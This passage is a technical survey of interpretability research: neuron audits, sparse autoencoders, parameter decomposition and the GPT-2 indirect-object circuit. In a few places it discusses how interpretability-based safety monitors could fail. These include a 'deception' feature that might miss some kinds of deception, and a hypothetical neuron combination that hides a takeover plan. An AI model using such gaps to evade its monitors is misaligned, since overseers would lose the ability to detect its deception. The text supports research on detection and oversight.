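Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step had a reason, but someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

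Superposition and recursive generalisation explain differently why two things share a neuron. In superposition, a network with too few neurons combines things because they rarely occur together, and many other combinations would have worked about as well. In recursive generalisation, the network combines things because they are similar in some useful way. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalisation, networks trained from different random seeds should often group the same things, which superposition gives no reason to expect.

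His main evidence is a set of retrained versions of InceptionV1. In the original, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added other researchers' architectural improvements, which were designed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. So the number of neurons was not the problem, at least in this layer. He blames poor learning in the later layers, made worse by weak tools.

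He also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. On the superposition account, a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated things, so the small versions should have the most confusing neurons. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. This is his strongest argument against that account, but InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into categories, while a language model has to deal with a vast number of rare facts and phrases. In the toy model, rare features were the ones that shared dimensions.

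Knowing how a neuron developed also has limited use. If understanding a neuron means being able to predict what it will do on new inputs, the description "iy and its offshoots" only partly succeeds. It explains in hindsight why the neuron responds to "do it yourself", but nobody could have predicted that phrase from the letters, and nobody can say what the next offshoot will be.

### What the audits counted

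Cammarata's figures for language models drew the most attention. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron adds its vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative, so the two poles can have unrelated effects. Choi and colleagues had written separate descriptions of the two poles for the same reason. Counting by pole is sensible, but it raises the share counted as clean, since a neuron that does a different thing at each pole counts as two clean poles.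 If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles, and many of these still do two different things.

Hindustan Times also reports a new audit of GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI described automatically in 2023. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with 1.7% in 2023.

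| Model and year | Neurons examined | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 | Description predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audits, by pole | One main job, related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models, units and criteria. The jump from 1.7% to 70% concerns a single model, and with 500 neurons the sampling error is only about 4 points either way, but the criterion also changed. In 2023, a neuron counted if its automatic description scored above 0.7. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail this test because the description was clumsy, or because the predicted strength of its response to each word was wrong. Conversely, a neuron can have one main meaning and still respond to much other text.

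Better tools also account for some of the rise, since Cammarata worked with modern AI tools. He gives an example of how a tool can make a neuron falsely appear polysemantic. One neuron responded to text about the Titanic and also had seemingly unrelated activations. Many of these occurred just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it had only looked at the preceding text.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as one thing. At low activations, the Titanic neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. He left out the overall score at first, then put it back because early readers felt lost without one. Considering only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures in the sets he examined more closely, which he describes as relatively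 small.

### Objections and the follow-up

The essay divided researchers. Some of the warmest praise came from people at OpenAI, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had also been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Dean Ball is hopeful too in his essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but he acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong about the neurons, or only about what follows from them.

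Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his complaint that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The two could disagree about the same activations of the "iy" neuron, because whether it counts as clean depends on whether a chain of associations is accepted as one job or a single property has to cover every case.

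Cammarata thinks it matters little where one draws this line. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, which are probably together because they are similar in ways relevant to the network's computation. This is reasonable if the groups are small and a researcher can list them. How many there are and whether the list is complete are then empirical questions.

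Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 10 November 2026), addresses this more directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the weak activations that look most confusing also matter least. But the loss is averaged over a lot of text, so a small increase could hide a large one in rare situations. The paper also has a section on restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, which occur when both sums in a gated neuron are negative. These activations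 tend to be small, so a weak activation can still be important.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases this way replaces the vague question of whether two texts are about the same thing with the more objective question of whether the network handles them through the same connections.

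AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers replaced a neuron with these predictions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. Text written from the descriptions could also activate a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

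The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. One of the neurons responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the subject is wealth inequality. A vaguer description, such as "economics", would separate those passages from most random ones. But it would wrongly include an article about a 1% rise in house prices, so a test needs near misses like this to distinguish precise descriptions from vague ones.

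Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the model misclassifies 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron is active in them. The model will probably find the one active passage, but it will also wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about 2% of the passages it flags will be correct. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures how well the description can stand in for the neuron, but it covers only strong activations.

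Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that a short description can cover. This largely answers Nanda's complaint about definitions, since it no longer matters much whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two.

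### Do the results hold for other models?

All the sparsity figures in the follow-up came from one model. In a post of 28 November, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three model families that have no separate experts. This supports the idea that larger models use their neurons more selectively. But 21.5% is still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. The number of neurons needed per token also rose with size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow a computation, because a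 larger model gives them more neurons to follow, even if each one is clearer.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, tested a different part of the claim by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This independently supports the view that neurons are less arbitrary than their inputs suggest. The 1% figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 2% to 4%. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still readable.

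Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons need no such training, which is useful when labelled examples aren't available. But the classifiers' usual advantage suggests that a single neuron doesn't capture everything the model represents about harmful text.

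### What clean neurons would leave open

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still not know what the network does with the combination, and a large model has far too many pairs to check by hand.

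Cammarata expects the size of the network to help here. As researchers understand more neurons, each new explanation has to fit with the ones around it, as in a crossword. It may then be easier to map the whole network than to look for one vague concept such as deception, which probably depends on many smaller parts. His most hopeful conclusion, which he calls highly speculative, is that this could be most of what interpretability needs. However, explanations constrain each other only where they connect, and an unknown function that appears in one rare combination may not connect to anything that anyone has checked.

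Overlap also seems unavoidable in the vector to which all of a transformer's neurons add their output for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, their output directions could not all be perpendicular. Later layers read from this vector, so, like the toy model with its five features, they can separate the overlapping outputs only if few neurons are strongly active at once. The sparsity that Goodfire measured suggests that this is roughly what happens.

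So Balsam doesn't expect one tool to be enough. He thinks neurons are already fairly sparse and tractable, but that the shared vector and the attention layers each need their own method.

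## Splitting activations and weights into readable parts

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for splitting the vector that all of a transformer's layers share. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature of the model, so that they can read overlapping features separately.

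Training a language model without polysemantic neurons would be more direct. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried this and gave up. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several things.

Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and the text contains four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty, but in the others it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours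 the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector from the model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),

and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the result:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

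The vector b_d is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts from x and the decoder adds back. After subtracting it, the encoder checks for each feature by taking the inner product of the result with one row of W_e. The numbers in b_e act as thresholds, because the ReLU turns any result below zero into zero. The list f has one entry per feature, usually far more entries than x has, and most of them are zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f and adds them up.

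Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of f, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct x perfectly from a meaningless mixture of directions.

The five directions from the toy model, spaced 72 degrees apart, illustrate this. Suppose x is the direction at 0 degrees, with length 1. The SAE can represent x as 1 times that direction, with a penalty of λ, or as 1.62 times the direction at 72 degrees plus 1.62 times the one at 288 degrees, with a penalty of 3.24λ. Both give the same vector, so minimizing the penalty selects the single feature. The encoder can produce this representation by multiplying each inner product by 1.447 and subtracting 0.447. This gives 1 for the active feature, 0 for its two neighbours and negative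 numbers for the other two, which the ReLU sets to 0.

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the SAE outputs a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa. For λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a = 0.9, so the SAE understates the feature by 10%. Newer designs avoid the problem by dropping the penalty on size. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold.

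Finding the sparsest way to write a vector in terms of a given dictionary is NP-hard, and a single layer with a ReLU cannot solve the problem in general. Bricken and colleagues chose such a layer as their encoder partly because of this limitation. The model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder, so a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot recover. Those features would be useless for explaining its outputs.

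### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. An SAE's features are numbered but not named, so people name them as they do neurons, by looking at the texts that activate them most or having a language model do so. Some features corresponded to clearly defined kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

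A one-layer model learns very little, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a useful one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the shared vector halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

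One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this label, the researchers took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each one fitted the label. When the activation was strong, nearly all the texts fitted. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks also activated the feature, but more weakly. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

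They then tested the feature by steering, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model writes. At 10 times the highest value seen in the data, the model began to write that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about, but weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, where its activation never gets near that level.

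Steering was more informative for a feature that responds to errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name and on a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both effects fit the feature's label, which makes them harder to explain as a general disturbance.

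Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

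Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. For a model whose shared vector has 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder of an SAE that size would contain about 8 trillion weights. Templeton and colleagues also thought that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

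The SAE can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it can describe New York City with a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state. But someone who searches the labels for "New York City" will not find it.

### Published dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date, and few research groups can afford to train dictionaries on this scale, so most now use published ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models, and another group released Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input.

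These dictionaries are available for every layer, but the ones people use are often much smaller than Anthropic's. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features per layer and about 10 to 20 active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists more public transcoders for Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models. Researchers are still working on the designs too. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, is about how to divide active features among layers instead of giving each layer the same number.

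### Where dictionaries fail

An SAE's error matters most when a researcher puts its reconstruction of the activations back into the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 that replaced the activations of just one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The modified model predicted text only about as well as a version of GPT-4 trained with 10% of the computation. So even an SAE this large left out much of what made GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less computation.

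A larger dictionary reduces the error but also changes the features. Among three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting. Some of it is harmless because the features describe the same thing at different levels of detail. But the loss does not determine how far splitting should go. In the extreme, an SAE could give every training example its own feature, which would be very sparse and accurate but would not explain how the model works.

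Splitting can also make the broader feature fail to activate on some inputs it should cover, which researchers call absorption. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to activate on words beginning with a certain letter but missed some of those words. The penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose the model represents the word "short" by adding a direction for "begins with S" to a perpendicular direction for "short", each with strength 1. An SAE with separate features for the two incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the directions, that feature alone can represent the word with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The "begins with S" feature is then inactive on "short", although the model still represents the letter.

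This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature labelled "deception" could work on every example a researcher tries and still miss a type of deception that a separate feature represents.

Results also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs trained with the older penalty.

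The features that differ may still be real. If the layer had 440,000 equally prominent features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two dictionaries would also share about 30%. But Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries tend to contain the most common concepts, so two of the same size should overlap much more than random selections would. I therefore think the low overlap counts against treating any one dictionary as the list of features the model uses, though less strongly than the 30% suggests.

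There may be no definitive list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's decoder, and many features split into more general ones. A feature for Einstein split into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No dictionary size is obviously right, because small dictionaries miss features and the features in large ones are often compounds.

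An SAE also returns a list of directions without showing how they are related. For example, seven separate features for the days of the week would not show that the days lie on a circle. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives this limitation as one reason for seeking another method.

Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs in practical work. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and of steering the models towards them, and found that SAEs were not competitive on either task. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and use the difference as a direction.

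In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that were not in the training data. A probe, a small classifier trained directly on the activations, did almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did clearly worse on the new types of request, where understandable features should have helped most. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

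Templeton and colleagues found features much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was not just reproducing neurons. This advantage is now in dispute too. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the parts of a model's own neuron layers are almost as easy to interpret as SAE features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. Both arguments fit Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

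### What dictionaries are still good for

Some of the poor steering results may come from choosing the wrong features. People usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but this doesn't determine what it does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the two separately and found that few features scored high on both. Removing features with little effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

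A more general reply is that in these comparisons, researchers specify the concept for the rival methods in advance. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to think of harmful intent and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so researchers can use it to find things that nobody thought to look for. For example, OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in models trained on insecure code. Few people would have trained a probe for it, because the training data contained only code.

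Dictionaries may also help when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues identified certain features using a few examples, then used the same examples to compute directions by subtraction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the corresponding SAE feature worked. This doesn't contradict *AxBench*, which had more examples for each concept.

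Consistent with this division of labour, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year as its negative results, and researchers use it mainly to explore. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for example, uses it to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Exploratory work treats a feature as a lead that other experiments can check. It can tolerate gaps in the dictionary better than a safety monitor can, because a gap leads to a missed discovery rather than a missed warning.

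### Splitting the weights

An SAE describes a model's working state at one point, but it doesn't show which weights produced that state or how later weights use it. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, reasoned that a model needs only some of its knowledge for any given input. If it has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps across many neurons in several layers, deleting that part of the weights shouldn't change its answer to a question about tax law.

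Their first method, published in January 2025, writes the complete set of weights as a sum of components. It asks for three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few layers, and as few directions within a layer, as possible.

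For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept a fixed number of the most important ones, and trained them to give the same output as the full model. This took a lot of compute because every component was as large as the model. The user also had to guess how many components an input needed, and a wrong guess led to wrong components.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with smaller pieces. Their method writes each weight matrix as

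W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where u and v are vectors. Applied to an activation x, one of these subcomponents gives u(v · x). It measures how far x points along v and writes that amount in the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also separate computations that overlap.

A small helper network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

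m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is also 1, and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. Training lowers the difference between the altered model's output and the original's, keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to W, and penalises large values of g. A subcomponent can therefore only count as unnecessary if removing any amount of it does no harm.

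Removing subcomponents by random amounts helps detect pairs that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to some output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests them together would classify both as unnecessary. Random amounts usually remove more of one than the other, which changes the output and exposes the pair.

### Tests on small networks

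The first test was the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. The network needs each column of its weight matrix only when the corresponding feature is active, so the right components are the five columns. Both methods found them, but the first made them about 10% too short, another kind of shrinkage, while the second got their lengths wrong by less than 1%.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an extra matrix that copies its two-dimensional input. An SAE or transcoder with more features could keep dividing such a layer into finer parts. Their method had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix but used only two of noticeable size, the fewest that can add up to the matrix.

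In a harder test, a network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The two methods disagreed about the outgoing weights. The first had found about 100 components, roughly one per function, while the second found a single block that the network uses for every function. Braun, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues now believe that a badly chosen setting made the first answer wrong. They have reasonable evidence, since the newer result matches the network's weights more closely. But they had not known the right answer for this part beforehand, even though they had designed the task.

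### How far the method has scaled

In April 2026, Goodfire and its collaborators applied a newer version of the method to a complete language model for the first time. The model is tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides removing subcomponents by random amounts, the newer version searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the subcomponents to withstand it.

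The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the model's 24 weight matrices, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many had a clear role, such as one in an attention layer that responded to "and", "or", "but" and the ampersand. Others did a single job across several attention heads. The tendency to attend to the preceding token came largely from one pair of subcomponents that acted in many heads, and removing their contribution eliminated the tendency in all of those heads. A researcher who studied heads one at a time would probably have attributed the behavior to the head where it was strongest.

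The table shows how well the model still predicts text when parts of the decomposition replace its weights. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
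| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the relevant one for a short explanation, and its result is not much better than the 10% for GPT-4 with an SAE. The comparison is loose because the SAE replaced one layer of a far larger model, while the decomposition covered all four layers of a small one. The decomposition also left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, which hold more than half of the small model's parameters.

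The decomposition was less prone to splitting than transcoders were. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders on the same model, the number in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. A decomposition that gave every input its own component would fail as soon as someone switched on the components for other inputs.

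The decomposition is much less robust than its objective requires. After a 20-step search for harmful ways to remove supposedly unnecessary parts, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the difference was 25, so some combinations of these parts matter a great deal. The researchers don't know how much of this is a real failure, since a long search can also add up many tiny effects that would never coincide in practice.

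The helper network is another weakness. It has eight layers and, based on its published dimensions, roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Anyone can check its output for a particular input by removing the parts it marks as unnecessary. But nobody has interpreted the helper network itself, so we don't know what rule it uses to determine when a part is needed.

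In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested the approach on larger models, using one weight matrix from each. They showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For Goodfire's method, the success rate was 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, so its components in the larger models were no easier to recognise than random collections of text.

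Cao and colleagues' own method reached 62% and 57% on the two larger models. It trains an SAE and a decomposition together, and each SAE feature switches one weight component on or off. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas Goodfire's method trains them against the output of the whole model, many layers later. When selected components were removed from the Qwen matrix, the effect on the intended feature relative to other features was 6.7 times as large as when random ones were removed. For Goodfire's components, it was 0.9 times as large. These measurements come from a competitor, and Goodfire's method has many settings that might need adjusting for each model, but Cao and colleagues also tried more favourable criteria and got nearly the same scores.

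The improved method does not require that the components add up to the original weights, or that unnecessary components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped these requirements because they had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. But the requirements were the main reason to expect that a decomposition reflects the model's real mechanisms and does not split into ever more components. Because the method uses an SAE to select the active components, the problems of dictionaries may well return.

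By late 2026, the largest model that anyone in this line of work had decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, from 2019. Cao and colleagues split its 72 weight matrices into 442,368 components. In one layer, a component active on the names of American broadcasters such as NBC and Fox feeds strongly into one active on news in general. With an SAE alone, a researcher could have found both topics in the activations but not the weights that connect them.

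Even so, a strong connection between two components doesn't fully explain what the model computes. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their diagrams show how much one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from the diagram alone.

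## Tracing one computation from input to output

Researchers can pick one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and follow the computation behind it instead of decomposing the whole model. Their basic tool is activation patching. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the model should continue with "John" instead. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model favors "Mary". Suppose this difference is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the changed one. A researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activations. They then run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved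 output from the changed sentence, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the difference stays at 3, the swap did not affect the choice between the names. If it drops to 1, the swap has closed 2 points of the 6-point gap between the sentences, so the head probably carries information about who is giving the drink.

Patching detects only the parts of the model that handle whatever differs between the two sentences the researcher compares. Both sentences here call for a person's name, so a head that only makes the model produce some name has the same output in both, and copying that output from one to the other changes nothing.

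### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to find the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

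For the second run, they used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This kept the grammar but removed the clue to the answer. They also refined the method, because ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect on the output with its effect through later heads. In path patching, the copied activation reaches only chosen later parts of the model, such as the final logits or a particular head. Wang and colleagues could therefore start at the output, find the heads that affect it directly, then find the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names.

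They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the sentence where John gives the drink, the groups work like this:

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to find "went", and send a similar signal |
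| S-inhibition heads | At the end, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads rule out the name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. When they fed a name through a name mover's weights, that name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads passed on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position mattered more. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

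The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when all other heads were replaced by their average output. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

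The explanation has large gaps. It omits the reason the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and it leaves out the neuron layers. The model still worked when Wang and colleagues removed any single neuron layer after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name, so the same circuit may not explain even a similar model.

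GPT-2 small is long out of date, but researchers still use this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model got 79.7% of such sentences right. The lower figure may reflect stricter scoring, since Wang and colleagues only compared the two names with each other and could count an answer as right even when the model's first choice was some other word. The circuit is now too well known to be a good test for automated methods, because an AI agent that reports it may have remembered it instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads by referring to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

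### From heads to features

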